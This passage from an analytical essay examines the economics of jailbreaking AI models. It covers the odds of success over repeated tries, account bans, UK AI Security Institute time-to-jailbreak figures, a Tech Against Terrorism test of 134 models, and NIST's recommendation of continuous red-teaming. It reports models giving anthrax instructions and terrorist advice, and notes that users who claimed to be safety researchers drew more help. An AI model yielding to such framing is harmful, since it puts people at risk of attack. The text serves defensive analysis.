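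Vassilev therefore proposes that, rather than seek perfect security, developers should make finding a new jailbreak cost more than attackers can spend, or at least more than it is worth to them. The second threshold is enough to stop a fraudster, who will give up once the search costs more than the fraud would bring in, but someone planning a massacre may stop only when they run out of money, time or skill.

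### Repeated tries, bans and new accounts

If each try has a chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, then

P(at least one success in *N* tries) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

At a chance of 0.1 per cent per try, 1,000 tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent. Now suppose the developer flags every failed try and bans an account after 20 flags. One account has a chance of only 1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or about 2 per cent. New accounts bring the figure back up:

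| Accounts used | Total tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 2% |
| 10 | 200 | 18% |
| 35 | 700 | 50% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 150 | 3,000 | 95% |

The ban still helps if accounts are expensive to replace. Let *c* be the price of a try, *a* the price of an account and *m* the number of tries before a ban. The average cost of the first success is

*c*/*p* + *a*/(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>).

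If a try costs 2 cents, the tries cost $20 on average. The attacker also needs about 50 accounts, which add $50 at $1 each. If each account requires a false identity that costs $100, the identities add about $5,000. Most of a ban's deterrent effect therefore comes from the identity check that an attacker has to pass to return.

A ban also depends on accurate flags. If the developer flags only a tenth of the failed tries, an account lasts for about 200 tries and its chance of success rises to about 18 per cent. If the developer mistakenly flags 1 per cent of a legitimate customer's requests, that customer would reach 20 flags after about 2,000 requests. The developer would have to let old flags expire, or give more weight to serious ones, to avoid banning its heaviest users.

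Real tries are rarely independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose one attacker in ten has a technique that works 1 per cent of the time and the other nine have nothing that works. The average chance per try is still 0.1 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of attackers succeed within 1,000 tries, compared with 63 per cent if every attacker had that average chance. An attacker who learns from refusals does better than the formula predicts. If the chance starts at 0.1 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, one account has about a 19 per cent chance of success within its 20 tries.

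The rate of 0.1 per cent is optimistic for many systems. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the institute's evaluations of 22 models included 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. If each of those was one successful attempt, the average success rate was about 3.4 per cent. At that rate, an attacker making 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. The average covers many models and types of request, so it is a poor guide to any one product, but it suggests that a ban after 20 flags offers real protection only when the other layers are strong.

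Bans mainly make it harder to search for a jailbreak. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* opens with a session in which AISI's testers sent thousands of automated prompts before an unnamed chatbot gave them instructions for making anthrax. An ordinary customer who did this from one account would risk a ban long before succeeding. But once someone has found a universal jailbreak and shared it, the next person may need only one try.

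### Whether jailbreaks are taking longer to find

The best-known evidence that jailbreaking is taking more effort comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested, and the jailbroken systems gave information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards.

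The institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models, which it calls only Model A and Model B. The models were released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Finding a jailbreak for Model A took 10 minutes, using a publicly known attack that got the model to comply with 98 per cent of the requests. Model B took more than seven hours and required a new, complex attack, which got 89 per cent compliance. The institute puts the increase in effort at about 40 times.

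The increase is real, but two models are too few to show a trend. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as one between model generations, but the institute does not say that the same company made both models. Its other comparisons show that the result depends heavily on which two models are compared. The table combines the institute's figures with those that Davies, who leads its red team, gave in a talk that month.

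| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Same model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The newest models from different companies differed by a factor of about ten, so part of a gap between two models could reflect who made them. The 40-fold figure also compares the time to apply a known attack to Model A with the time to invent a new one for Model B, and it leaves out the time someone spent discovering the first attack. If the new attack became public and nobody fixed the weakness, Model B might also take ten minutes to jailbreak.

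Davies calls time to jailbreak a rough metric. It depends on the skill of the testers, who also improve, so the figures could understate how much the defences have strengthened. Automation also complicates the measurement, because an attack can need fewer hours of human work but more computing. At $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time would cost only $1,400, though the institute expects a novice to need far longer.

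The improvement came from companies' investment in safeguards, not simply from better models. In data from a public red-teaming competition, the institute found that a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. So a company that releases a more capable model without strengthening its safeguards can't assume it will be harder to jailbreak.

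By late November 2026, UK AISI's website listed no second edition of the report, so there is no directly comparable update. AISI needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 and often found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, but those tests covered cyber misuse, so they can't extend the biological comparison. They do show that skilled testers still needed hours to jailbreak well-defended models in 2026.

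Many other models remain easy to misuse. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) covers a test by Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based group, which gave 134 models 627 requests that a terrorist might make. Eighty-one models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and only two provisionally passed. If one useful answer was enough to fail, the number of failures exaggerates the models' weakness, since a model that helped with only 0.5 per cent of requests would have about a 96 per cent chance of failing. The response rates are more informative. Users who said they were terrorists got usable answers just under 2 per cent of the time, compared with 16.9 per cent for users who said they were safety researchers. Lying about their purpose could therefore get users more help from these models, without many hours of searching for a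 jailbreak.

The group also found that it could strip the safety measures from leading models within three days, and all 13 modified models it tested failed. Attackers can switch to such modified models when a closed model is too hard to break.

### Red-teaming, updates and limiting damage

Vassilev recommends a three-part programme, which NIST presents as a replacement for "one and done" security. Red teams constantly search for new adversarial prompts, developers keep updating the guardrails against what the teams find, and organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

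AISI has broken every system it tested, in some cases again after repairs. That record is a better reason to expect more jailbreaks than a theorem about program lengths, so the programme doesn't depend on the proof.

Constant red-teaming removes the easiest attacks, so outsiders have to search longer. Fast updates also reduce how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak. Suppose a fraudster spends $5,000 to find a jailbreak that brings in $500 a day. The fraudster earns $15,000 and makes a profit if the developer takes 30 days to fix it, but earns only $2,500 and loses money if the fix takes five days. Vassilev accepts that the constant work may be expensive. Updates can also make a model less useful to legitimate users, as when Anthropic's rapid retraining raised over-refusal on difficult biology questions.

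Damage is easiest to limit in cybersecurity, where a system's owner can isolate it, fix the flaw and restore the data. It is much harder to limit in biology, where one complete set of instructions might be all an attacker needs from the model. After that, most of the remaining protection comes from the practical difficulty of making a weapon and from public health.

The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can give people time to prepare those outside defences, by delaying when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. It calls this delay an adaptation buffer. The buffer is temporary because the cost of developing a model with any given capability has historically fallen quickly, and the new developers who can then afford to build one may safeguard it less well.
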